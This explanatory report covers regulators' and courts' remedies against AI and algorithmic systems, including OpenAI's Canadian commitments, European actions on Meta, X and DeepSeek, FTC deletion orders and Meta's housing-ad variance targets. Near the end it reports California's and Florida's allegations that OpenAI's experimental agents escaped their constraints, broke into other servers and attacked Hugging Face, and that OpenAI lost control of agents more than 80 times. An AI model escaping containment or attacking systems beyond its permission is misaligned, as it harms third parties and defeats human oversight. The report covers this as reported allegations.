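The most fundamental change is the filter, which detects names of private individuals, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details in web pages and licensed data, and masks them so that the model doesn't learn from them. OpenAI told the regulators that it had used the filter throughout the development of its current models. The company still collects and keeps the unfiltered data. The regulators accepted that the filter may significantly reduce the personal information used in training, but they had not tested the newer models themselves.

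The recommended disclaimer would have told users how often ChatGPT's answers about people are right. OpenAI did not promise to display such a figure in the chat window, although related figures now exist. On PersonQA, a test with questions about individuals, OpenAI's models averaged 41% accuracy without web access, with scores ranging from 15.5% to 70%. On a different test, which asks for biographies of notable people, the newer GPT-5-Thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. The regulators took this as evidence of real improvement. Neither result is much of a guide to the accuracy of answers about Morell, because a model has far less material on a private bookkeeper than on a notable person.

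OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on either, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The federal commissioner gave weight to the retirements because they ended the use of models trained on too much personal data. They are harder to credit to the regulators, since developers replace old models for commercial reasons and OpenAI had retired both at least a year before the final report.

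Most of the remaining promises concern information. OpenAI agreed to publish a Canadian blog post on its privacy practices, explain its training sources in plainer language, make it easier to read the files users receive when they request their data, and confirm that it had locked away old datasets. It also made a promise about ChatGPT's answers, agreeing to *test* a measure that would make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives. The deadlines were 6 August and 6 November 2026. OpenAI is to send the four authorities quarterly reports with supporting evidence until it has met every commitment.

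The report also describes how OpenAI handles requests for correction. Under this process, Morell would have to prove her identity and send links to the chats. OpenAI would check whether the model repeats the false claim, and might then train it further to correct the error. If that failed, OpenAI would put her name on a blocklist, and ChatGPT would stop answering questions about her. More recently, OpenAI has also been able to prompt the model to search the web before it answers a question about someone who has asked for a correction.

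OpenAI would not correct or block information unless it could establish that the information was about this Ida Morell and nobody else. The company gave the regulators no figures on how often this happens. The regulators first found the procedure inadequate, but accepted it after OpenAI added web search and the training filter.

### Four authorities, different outcomes

The federal commissioner cannot issue orders. It considered every part of the complaint justified but "conditionally resolved", meaning that the matter would be settled if OpenAI kept its promises.

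The British Columbia and Alberta authorities reached a harsher conclusion than the federal commissioner, finding that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for the scraped data behind its models. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Scassa attributes the difference to the wording of the statutes. Federal law recognises implied consent, while the two provincial laws allow only narrower forms that OpenAI's practices did not satisfy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* therefore lists both provinces' complaints as unresolved. Both provincial authorities can issue orders, but they joined the federal recommendations and agreed to monitor OpenAI's commitments.

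The Quebec authority considered the complaint resolved on OpenAI's purposes, individual rights and accountability, but unresolved on consent and retention. It made no finding on accuracy, because Quebec law requires information to be accurate only when an organisation uses it to make a decision about the person. The authority recommended that OpenAI replace its opt-out for training on users' chats with an opt-in, but OpenAI's commitments do not include this change. It reserved the right to investigate further or issue an order.

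People in British Columbia and Alberta can use a chatbot even though their provincial regulators found that the developer trained its models without the consent that provincial law requires. An order that fully addressed this finding would have had to deal with the models themselves.

### Training on social media posts

Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, after discussions with the Irish DPC, Meta agreed to pause the plan across the European Economic Area. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. By the time Meta began training in May 2025, it had made its notices clearer, improved its objection form, and added safeguards to de-identify the data and filter the models' outputs.

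The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. That fairly describes the safeguards, but Meta still trains on the posts of adults who do not object, as it originally proposed. The DPC imposed no fine and made no finding of infringement, so the pause and the safeguards depend on Meta's agreement. The output filter is the only change that acts directly on what the models produce.

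Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, obtained a similar result through a more formal process. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais for non-compliance. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta presented a compliance plan. The plan again combined notice with an opt-out. Meta would notify users and offer a simpler way to object, including to people without accounts. It would also exclude minors' data.

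The DPC took a harder line with X, whose public posts xAI was using to train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the disputed processing, and in September it made the undertaking permanent. The case ended there. The undertaking covered posts from EU users that X had processed between May and August 2024, which left the use of later posts open, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into Grok's training. (The later dispute over Grok's image editing concerns outputs.)

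### DeepSeek, Replika and Character.AI

Italy's most durable measure is its ban on DeepSeek, which was still in force in March 2026. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data, after millions of people had downloaded it within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). DeepSeek had said that European data protection law did not apply to it.

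Italy's privacy regulator had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, but the country's competition authority later accepted the company's commitments on hallucination warnings, after negotiating the wording of a banner on the chatbot. These commitments are based on the assumption that Italians are using the service.

South Korea's privacy authority, the PIPC, obtained more from DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads in the country in February 2025 after the PIPC raised concerns. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in China, and recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts destroyed. DeepSeek added an opt-out from training and a privacy policy in Korean, and made the app available again in late April.

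The Garante has also acted against companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In February 2023 it blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had no adequate legal basis for its processing, gave users poor information and did not effectively check their ages. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US company behind Character.AI €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the faults included poor privacy information, weak protection of minors and a late risk assessment. The findings in both cases resemble those in the annulled ChatGPT decision.

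### Complaints by the people concerned

Several people have complained to European authorities about false statements that ChatGPT made about them. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained in Poland about invented biographical details. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Austria about inaccurate data, which the Austrian authority passed to Ireland under the one-stop-shop rule. In March 2025 noyb filed another on behalf of a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer. No decision is known to have been made on any of the three complaints.

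The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that OpenAI has dealt with some false statements after they became public, but that it gave the Canadian regulators no assurance that similar ones were unlikely to recur. An Australian mayor prepared a defamation claim over ChatGPT's answers but dropped it. Someone in Morell's position can ask OpenAI for a correction or a block, and can complain to her national authority, which would probably forward the complaint to the Irish regulator. But no published European decision orders a developer to stop its model from making a false statement about a named person.

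### Informal pressure and formal decisions

The Cross-Border Data Forum subtitles its account of European enforcement "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That description is accurate for the launch of ChatGPT. After the Italian fine, an official at another European authority said privately that its decision on OpenAI was ready and about to be published, but it had not appeared by March 2026. The description would be too sweeping for generative AI as a whole, given the DeepSeek ban and the fines on Luka and Character.AI's developer.

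The same article argues that regulators achieved a good deal without formal decisions, and that companies would not have made these changes voluntarily. The argument is well supported where a change quickly followed a regulator's action. OpenAI had months to offer Italians an opt-out but did so only after the ban, within weeks. Meta paused a plan it had already announced, and X gave its undertaking during a court case.

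The link between enforcement and system changes is weaker in Canada. OpenAI built its training filter and web search function during a three-year investigation, but it had other reasons for both, including investigations elsewhere and competition from chatbots that cite sources. The promises that clearly came from the final negotiations were mostly to provide notices, clearer data exports and reports.

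Changes that regulators obtain informally can also outlast formal ones. The Canadian report of May 2026 still lists the opt-out from training among ChatGPT's controls, two months after the court in Rome annulled the fine. An appeal could not have removed the opt-out, because OpenAI had built it into the product and had little to gain from taking it out.

Informal pressure has left the legal questions unresolved. No European court has ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training the first ChatGPT models, so other developers cannot tell from this case what the law requires. The results are also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can see a notice or try an opt-out, but outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI for information about how well its training filter works.

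A regulator's leverage also depends on what the company stands to lose. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy, so the Garante could offer to lift its temporary ban in exchange for concessions. DeepSeek made changes for South Korea's privacy authority within about ten weeks, but Italy's ban on DeepSeek had lasted more than a year by March 2026 without a comparable settlement.

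## What have US consumer protection authorities ordered?

The FTC has obtained at least seven orders to destroy models or algorithms, though in most of these cases the product was already out of use. None of the privacy cases above produced an order to destroy a model. The FTC's orders about AI advertising restrict what companies claim but do not require changes to the product. Texas has settled one case about accuracy claims, and several states sued chatbot developers in 2026.

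The table shows what each order did to products that people were using at the time.

| Order | Main remedy | Effect on a product in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Delete Facebook users' data and algorithms derived from it | None; the company had collapsed |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Destroy face recognition models built with users' photos | Photo app had closed; company could sell models trained on other data |
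| WW (Weight Watchers), 2022 | Destroy models built with children's data | Children's app could continue with parental consent |
| Ring, 2023 | Delete models derived from customers' videos | Cameras stayed on sale |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Destroy models built with pupils' data | None; US service had ended |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Five-year ban on face recognition, deletion, conditions for later use | None; the system had ended in 2020 |
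| Avast, 2024 | Delete browsing data and algorithms derived from it | None; the subsidiary selling the data had closed |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas), 2024 | Disclose accuracy correctly, inform hospital staff | Words only |
| Rytr, 2024 | Stop offering a tool that writes customer reviews | Removed one function; FTC set the order aside in 2025 |
| DoNotPay, 2025 | Stop unsupported claims, notify subscribers | Words only |
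| Workado, 2025 | Stop unsupported accuracy claims, notify customers | Words only |

### The text of a deletion order

Everalbum offered a photo storage app called Ever and sold face recognition software under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

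The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete or destroy any "Affected Work Product" within 90 days. The term covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information that Everalbum had collected from Ever's users. Under the order, biometric information includes ordinary pictures of a person's face.

The words "in part" make this requirement strict. Suppose Everalbum had trained a model on ten million faces, of which ten thousand came from Ever. It would have to delete the whole model, even if it could show that those ten thousand barely affected the model's performance. The FTC would not have to measure their influence, which would be difficult.

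The order also covered *face embeddings*, the sets of numbers that software derives from a picture of a face to compare that face with others. Everalbum could keep a user's embeddings if that user gave express consent within the 90 days, but the order contains no such exception for models.

For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the material. If another law or a pending lawsuit required it to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why, then swear to the deletion within 30 days of that duty ending. The FTC can demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, interview staff who agree to it, and pose as a customer. The order does not provide for an outside expert to inspect the company's systems, so it relies mainly on the threat of prosecution for a false statement. (Whether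 anyone can verify such a deletion is a question for a later section.)

The order also restricts future training. Before Everalbum uses a person's biometric information to train or alter a face recognition model, it must explain all its purposes for the information, separately from any privacy policy or terms of use, and get the person's express consent. This opt-in gives people who never look at their settings more protection than the opt-outs that privacy regulators obtained from OpenAI and Meta. The consent requirement does not apply to services offered only outside the United States. The order lasts at least 20 years and binds the company's successors.

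### Why the FTC began to demand deletion

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. He contrasted it with the FTC's earlier settlements with Google, which paid $170 million over children's data, and Facebook, which paid $5 billion for violating a previous privacy order. Those settlements let both companies keep the algorithms they had improved with the data.

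Rebecca Slaughter, who became acting chair of the FTC in 2021, compared deletion with the recovery of money. The FTC routinely makes companies give up the proceeds of deceptive sales. In a statement quoted by the law firm Weil (2021), she said the same principle can apply to companies that misuse consumers' data.

On this reasoning, deletion takes away what the company gained. It does not set a standard for the next model, so Everalbum could have trained a replacement on other photos and still complied, even if the replacement misidentified people just as often. The reasoning also would not help Ida Morell, the bookkeeper whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted fraudster, if the developer had obtained the newspaper reports about her lawfully.

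### Deletion after the product had closed

In five of the seven cases, the product or business involved had shut down before the company settled or the FTC issued its order. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and the FTC issued its order in 2019. Edmodo, an education platform, had ended its US service before it settled in 2023. The antivirus company Avast had closed the subsidiary that sold its users' browsing histories four years before its settlement. Everalbum closed the Ever app in August 2020. The company said the face recognition model it released the following month used no Ever photos.

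These orders did not take away anything the public was using, but they still had a purpose, because a company can reuse or sell a model after closing the product it came from.

The FTC alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent through Kurbo, its weight-management app for children. WW had to destroy models built with that data but could keep offering the app if it obtained consent. Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. It had to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully and add safeguards on human review. Both companies still had products on the market, but neither settlement required the remaining software to reach a particular level of accuracy.

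### Rite Aid's ban and the conditions for ending it

The Rite Aid settlement of December 2023 required more than deletion. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It worked with two contractors to build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones.

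The system produced thousands of false matches, according to the FTC. It sometimes matched a customer with someone Rite Aid had added to the database because of an incident thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers around the store, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. These customers had a problem much like Morell's, since a system had wrongly linked them to a crime and other people acted on the result.

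The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track false matches afterwards. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones.

Under the settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. It had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos, and 60 days to identify third parties that had received copies and tell them to do the same, according to HIPAA Journal.

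After five years, Rite Aid could use the technology again only if it had a monitoring programme, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. According to Baker Botts, another law firm, the programme had to include written assessments, safeguards, testing, staff training, documentation and an evaluation of each system. It had to address risks such as financial harm, damage to reputation and severe emotional distress, as well as disproportionate effects by race, sex, age or disability. If Rite Aid could not control the risks, it had to stop using the system.

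During the ban, similar duties applied to biometric security systems that did not use face recognition, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). Rite Aid also had to notify people when it enrolled them in a biometric database and when it acted against them because of a match, and it had to answer their complaints in writing. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

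This is much closer to regulating a system's behaviour than DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations. It identifies the harms, requires testing and attaches a consequence to failure. However, the FTC's summary of the settlement gives no maximum rate of false matches, so Rite Aid would have had to judge first whether it had the risks under control. (The housing advertising settlement with Meta, described in the next section, did set numerical targets.)

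The conditions will probably never be tested. Rite Aid had stopped using the software more than three years before the settlement, as its executives pointed out in Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

### Claims made for AI products

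In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned deceptive business opportunities, which FTC staff considered an old kind of fraud, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The other two, against DoNotPay and Rytr, concerned what an AI product could do. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer".

DoNotPay offered subscribers a service that generated legal documents. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched the work of a human lawyer. Under the order, DoNotPay paid $193,000, notified past subscribers about the case and agreed not to claim that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence, but it did not have to improve the documents.

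The FTC took the same approach under the next administration. Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado agreed to make claims about effectiveness only with reliable evidence, keep that evidence, and email customers about the settlement.

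After such an order, Workado can still sell the same detector. A teacher who runs a pupil's essay through it is just as likely to get a false result, although a school comparing products is less likely to buy it because of an invented accuracy figure. The order also gives the company a reason to improve the detector, since it may advertise 98% accuracy again once it can prove it. The remedy is reasonable if the legal wrong is a false claim to buyers, but it gives much less protection to the pupil, who did not choose the product and may never see the advertisement.

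### Rytr and the FTC's change of position

Rytr sells an AI writing service that included a tool for generating customer reviews. Some users had produced hundreds or even thousands of them. The FTC alleged that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive consumers and that offering the tool was itself an unfair practice. Rytr settled and, unlike DoNotPay, had to give up a function. The December 2024 order banned it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews or testimonials.

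The FTC approved the Rytr order over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In July the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent. This was its first action under that instruction, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

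In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concludes that its original complaint against Rytr did not describe a violation of Section 5. It considers three ways a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: providing deceptive marketing material, selling something inherently deceptive, or supplying a product when it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it unlawfully. Rytr had not written any false marketing itself, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The complaint also did not allege that Rytr knew its users were breaking the law, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

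On unfairness, the commission found no adequate allegation of substantial injury to consumers and no evidence that the harm outweighed the tool's benefits. It repeated Ferguson's 2024 argument that the theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

The lack of evidence that the generated reviews were published is a serious weakness in the original case. A person who generates a thousand reviews probably does not intend to use them honestly, but the FTC had to allege more than that. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because the order banned only a tool for a task with an obvious risk of fraud and left Rytr free to sell its general writing service.

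The commission also wrote that it would continue to hold companies accountable when they use AI to break the law or deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. Cases about advertising therefore fit its current policy. An order that removes a function because other people might misuse it will be much harder to obtain.

The reasoning undermines the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders less, because the FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving its own users and described actual injuries to Rite Aid's customers. Still, the reversal shows that the FTC can set aside a consent order even if the company has complied with it. The FTC may reopen an order whenever it decides that the public interest requires it, and a company that wants to be free of its obligations has little reason to object.

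### Texas and Pieces Technologies

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000.

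The state's investigators concluded that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). The press release gives no alternative estimate. Legal Newsline reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement.

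Pieces agreed to correctly disclose the accuracy of its products and to ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. It paid no penalty, although Texas law allowed up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World (2024) notes. The press release mentions no duty to reduce the number of errors.

The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance". If Pieces breaks it, the breach is prima facie evidence that the company has violated the consumer protection statute, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*. The state can reopen the matter at any time, and individuals keep their right to sue.

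Disclosure suits this case better than most chatbot cases because hospitals are professional buyers that can test a product, compare it with others and change how their staff use it. They can use a correct error rate, but they learn almost nothing from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Patients still depend on a nurse or doctor noticing when a summary is wrong.

### The state suits of 2026

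In January 2026 Kentucky sued the developer of the companion chatbot Character.AI over alleged harm to minors. Most of the later suits named OpenAI. The requests in these cases show what the states think a court could order, but they are not yet remedies.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, in what the state's attorney general called the first suit by a state against the company (Fortune, 2026). Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped people plan mass shootings and fostered addiction in minors. It also alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable without disclosing in its advertisements that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

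The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) ends with requests for three permanent injunctions:

- OpenAI must stop the practices that violate Florida's consumer protection and public nuisance laws.
- It must not collect or process data from children under 13 without notice to parents and verifiable parental consent. Parents must be able to review the data and refuse further use, and OpenAI must protect the data and not demand more than a child's use of ChatGPT reasonably requires.
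- It must stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

Florida also wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

The second request would change how OpenAI handles data and who can use ChatGPT, and the third would require disclosures. Only the first could change the model's answers about suicide or violence, and it does not specify how. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so a judge who granted the first request would have to make it more specific.

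Florida's complaint argues that ChatGPT has a defective design, and that OpenAI could have built it without the harmful features or tested it more thoroughly. But on that claim it seeks damages, and it does not specify an alternative design for the court to impose. It also does not expressly request the destruction of models trained on children's data, a remedy the FTC obtained against WW and Edmodo.

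On 28 September Florida went further and asked a state court to immediately restrict ChatGPT's operation in the state. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that Florida cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into other organisations' servers.

Attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in mid-October and demanded strong safeguards, particularly for young users (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under state consumer protection laws, over harmful advice and a design it considers addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over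 ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

California's suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, concerns how OpenAI tests its models. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models, tested them in an environment with known flaws and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

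The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and more accurate statements could remedy that. Such statements would not have protected Hugging Face, which could not have avoided the attack by reading a warning. To address this harm, an order would have to change how OpenAI contains and monitors its models before release.

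## Which orders reached the system itself, and did its behaviour change?

The best-documented change followed a 2022 settlement over housing advertisements. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to change the software that controls who sees these ads, and a court bound it to numerical targets for the result. Independent researchers later found that the changed software shows ads to a different mix of people, but reaches fewer people for the same money.

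The evidence is weaker for other systems. Tesla changed its driver assistance software in two recalls, xAI restricted image editing in Grok, and Anthropic put a new filter around a model it had withdrawn. None of these companies had to meet a published numerical target.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

The US Fair Housing Act prohibits housing discrimination, including in advertisements. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and others from their audience. Facebook promised to close the loopholes. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, it limited the choices open to housing advertisers, but researchers kept finding skewed audiences.

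The skew persisted because the advertiser's choices only partly determine who sees an ad. Suppose a landlord in Houston asks Facebook to show an ad for a flat to any adult in the city. The budget covers only a fraction of them, so Meta's software favours the users it predicts are most likely to click. If it predicts more clicks from white users, Black users will see the ad less often, even though the landlord excluded nobody.

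The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the company fed information about users' sex and race into these predictions and that, as a result, the people who saw a housing ad differed from those eligible to see it. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled within days.

### The targets

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, according to the Justice Department's case page. It also stopped using a tool that delivered housing ads to people who resembled other users, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The settlement did not specify how well this system had to work. The two sides negotiated the targets over the next six months, and in January 2023 the court ordered Meta to meet them.

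*Variance* here means the gap between two audiences. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with more weight for people who see more ads. The actual audience consists of those who saw this particular ad. Meta counts impressions, where one impression is one showing of the ad, and calculates each group's share in both audiences:

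variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose women make up 55% of the eligible audience for the Houston flat and men 45%, but women receive 70% of the impressions and men 30%. Each share is off by 15 percentage points. Half the sum of the two differences is 15%, so 15 of every 100 impressions would have to go to men instead of women to match the eligible audience.

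The order requires only a set share of housing ads to stay within a variance of 10%, and a lower share to stay within 5%. The table shows the targets for ads with at least 300 impressions, and a later result.

| Characteristic and maximum variance | Ads required to comply by April 2023 | Required by the end of 2023 and afterwards | Result for May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
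| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Ads with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly stricter targets. At first, Meta narrowly met the final race targets. From September to December 2023, 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit and 58.8% were within the 5% limit, according to Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

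### How Meta shifts an audience

Each time a Facebook user is due to see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an automatic auction. Meta multiplies an ad's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and adds a score for the ad's quality. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Variance Reduction System adjusts bids. While an ad is running, the system measures the audience so far and compares it with the eligible audience. It then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to narrow the gap. A machine learning module decides whether to raise or lower the bid based on the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, without receiving that person's sex or race.

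The remedy is therefore close to an output filter. Meta added software that counteracts the effect of its click predictions on the audience. It did not have to retrain the prediction model to stop favouring one group.

To measure the audience, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It keeps no record of race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas and adds random noise to protect privacy. The targets therefore apply to estimated race, and the results depend partly on how accurate the estimates are.

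### The outside reviewer

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Meta had to report its results to the department and Guidehouse every four months and give them any information they needed to verify compliance. The court would decide any disputes.

In *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse recalculated each ad's variance from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads to check whether Meta's procedures sampled audiences, estimated race and added up impressions correctly.

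The firm found flaws, such as impressions missing from the calculation because Meta did not know a user's sex or postal area. For a worst-case estimate, it then counted every seriously affected ad as a failure, and the share of ads within the 10% limit for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

This procedure is good at catching calculation errors but much weaker at catching wrong inputs, because Guidehouse did not run its own ads to see who received them. Guidehouse also received no information on what the system cost advertisers.

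### An independent test

Imana and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, bought ads as ordinary customers. They wanted to run the same ad with and without the Variance Reduction System, but Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and declaring an ad switches the system on. They therefore ran ads for things other than housing and declared one copy of each as a housing ad, which Meta does not prevent.

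The researchers chose six ads: one for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They drew audiences of 30,000 people, balanced by race and sex, from North Carolina's voter records. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that a viewer's location revealed it. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

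Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

These figures have a weakness. The researchers could not see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that the system had adjusted. Adjusted ads will tend to look close to their own average. The raw audience shares are better evidence. When the team ran the hair product ad normally, 60 to 65% of impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as housing, the share was 43 to 44% in all three repetitions. (The lists were half Black, but Meta could match some groups' names to accounts more often than others', which may explain why the share was below half.)

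The same ad allows a comparison of binding and voluntary measures. In January 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* announced that the company would extend the system to ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60% of impressions went to Black users. That is nearer to the result without correction than to the result for housing, and variance stayed above 10%. This suggests that Meta corrected delivery far less where no court had set a figure, although the comparison used only one ad and three audiences and so does not show the average effect on job ads.

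### Costs and gaps

Across the 36 pairs, ads under the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared. Imana and colleagues call this *levelling down*, meaning that the system narrows a gap by reducing one group's access without improving the other's.

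Levelling down does not breach the order, because the targets apply to the proportions of an audience, not its size. A landlord could reduce the variance by showing the Houston flat to half as many white users and no more Black users.

The researchers also tried a simpler method. They split the $20 equally between four campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. This reached more people than Meta's system in the great majority of comparisons for each group they examined. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design and was not an unavoidable result of balancing the audience. Advertisers could not use this method for housing ads themselves because, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out, platforms do not let them target such ads by demographic group. Meta would have to split the budget for them.

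Counting impressions rather than people creates another gap. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad for a flat that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, even though it reached 100 men and only one woman.

The order also counts every ad equally, however many impressions it receives. Up to 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10% limit for race, and Meta may choose which ones. Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads and found that exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of the sample's impressions. Meta could have done this and still passed Guidehouse's review, though there is no evidence that it did.

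Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not address discrimination based on disability or national origin. The government's complaint alleged both, along with discrimination based on religion and family status, but the targets cover only sex and race or ethnicity.

Even with these gaps, the remedy went further than any comparable one. Four years after the settlement, *Into the Unknown* still describes Meta's system as an exception, because other advertising platforms' targeting rules do not correct skewed delivery. Meta's duty to meet the targets ended when the settlement expired on 27 June 2026. No published measurement of its housing ads since then is known.

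### Two Tesla recalls

In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must recall the cars and repair them, and the repair can be a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) supervises recalls and can investigate whether a repair works.

Early in 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose experimental Full Self-Driving software could let them roll slowly through a stop sign when it detected no traffic nearby. Tesla had programmed this behaviour deliberately. After discussions with NHTSA, the company disabled it with an update sent over the internet. Owners didn't have to do anything, and anyone driving a recalled car could check the change at a stop sign on a quiet junction.

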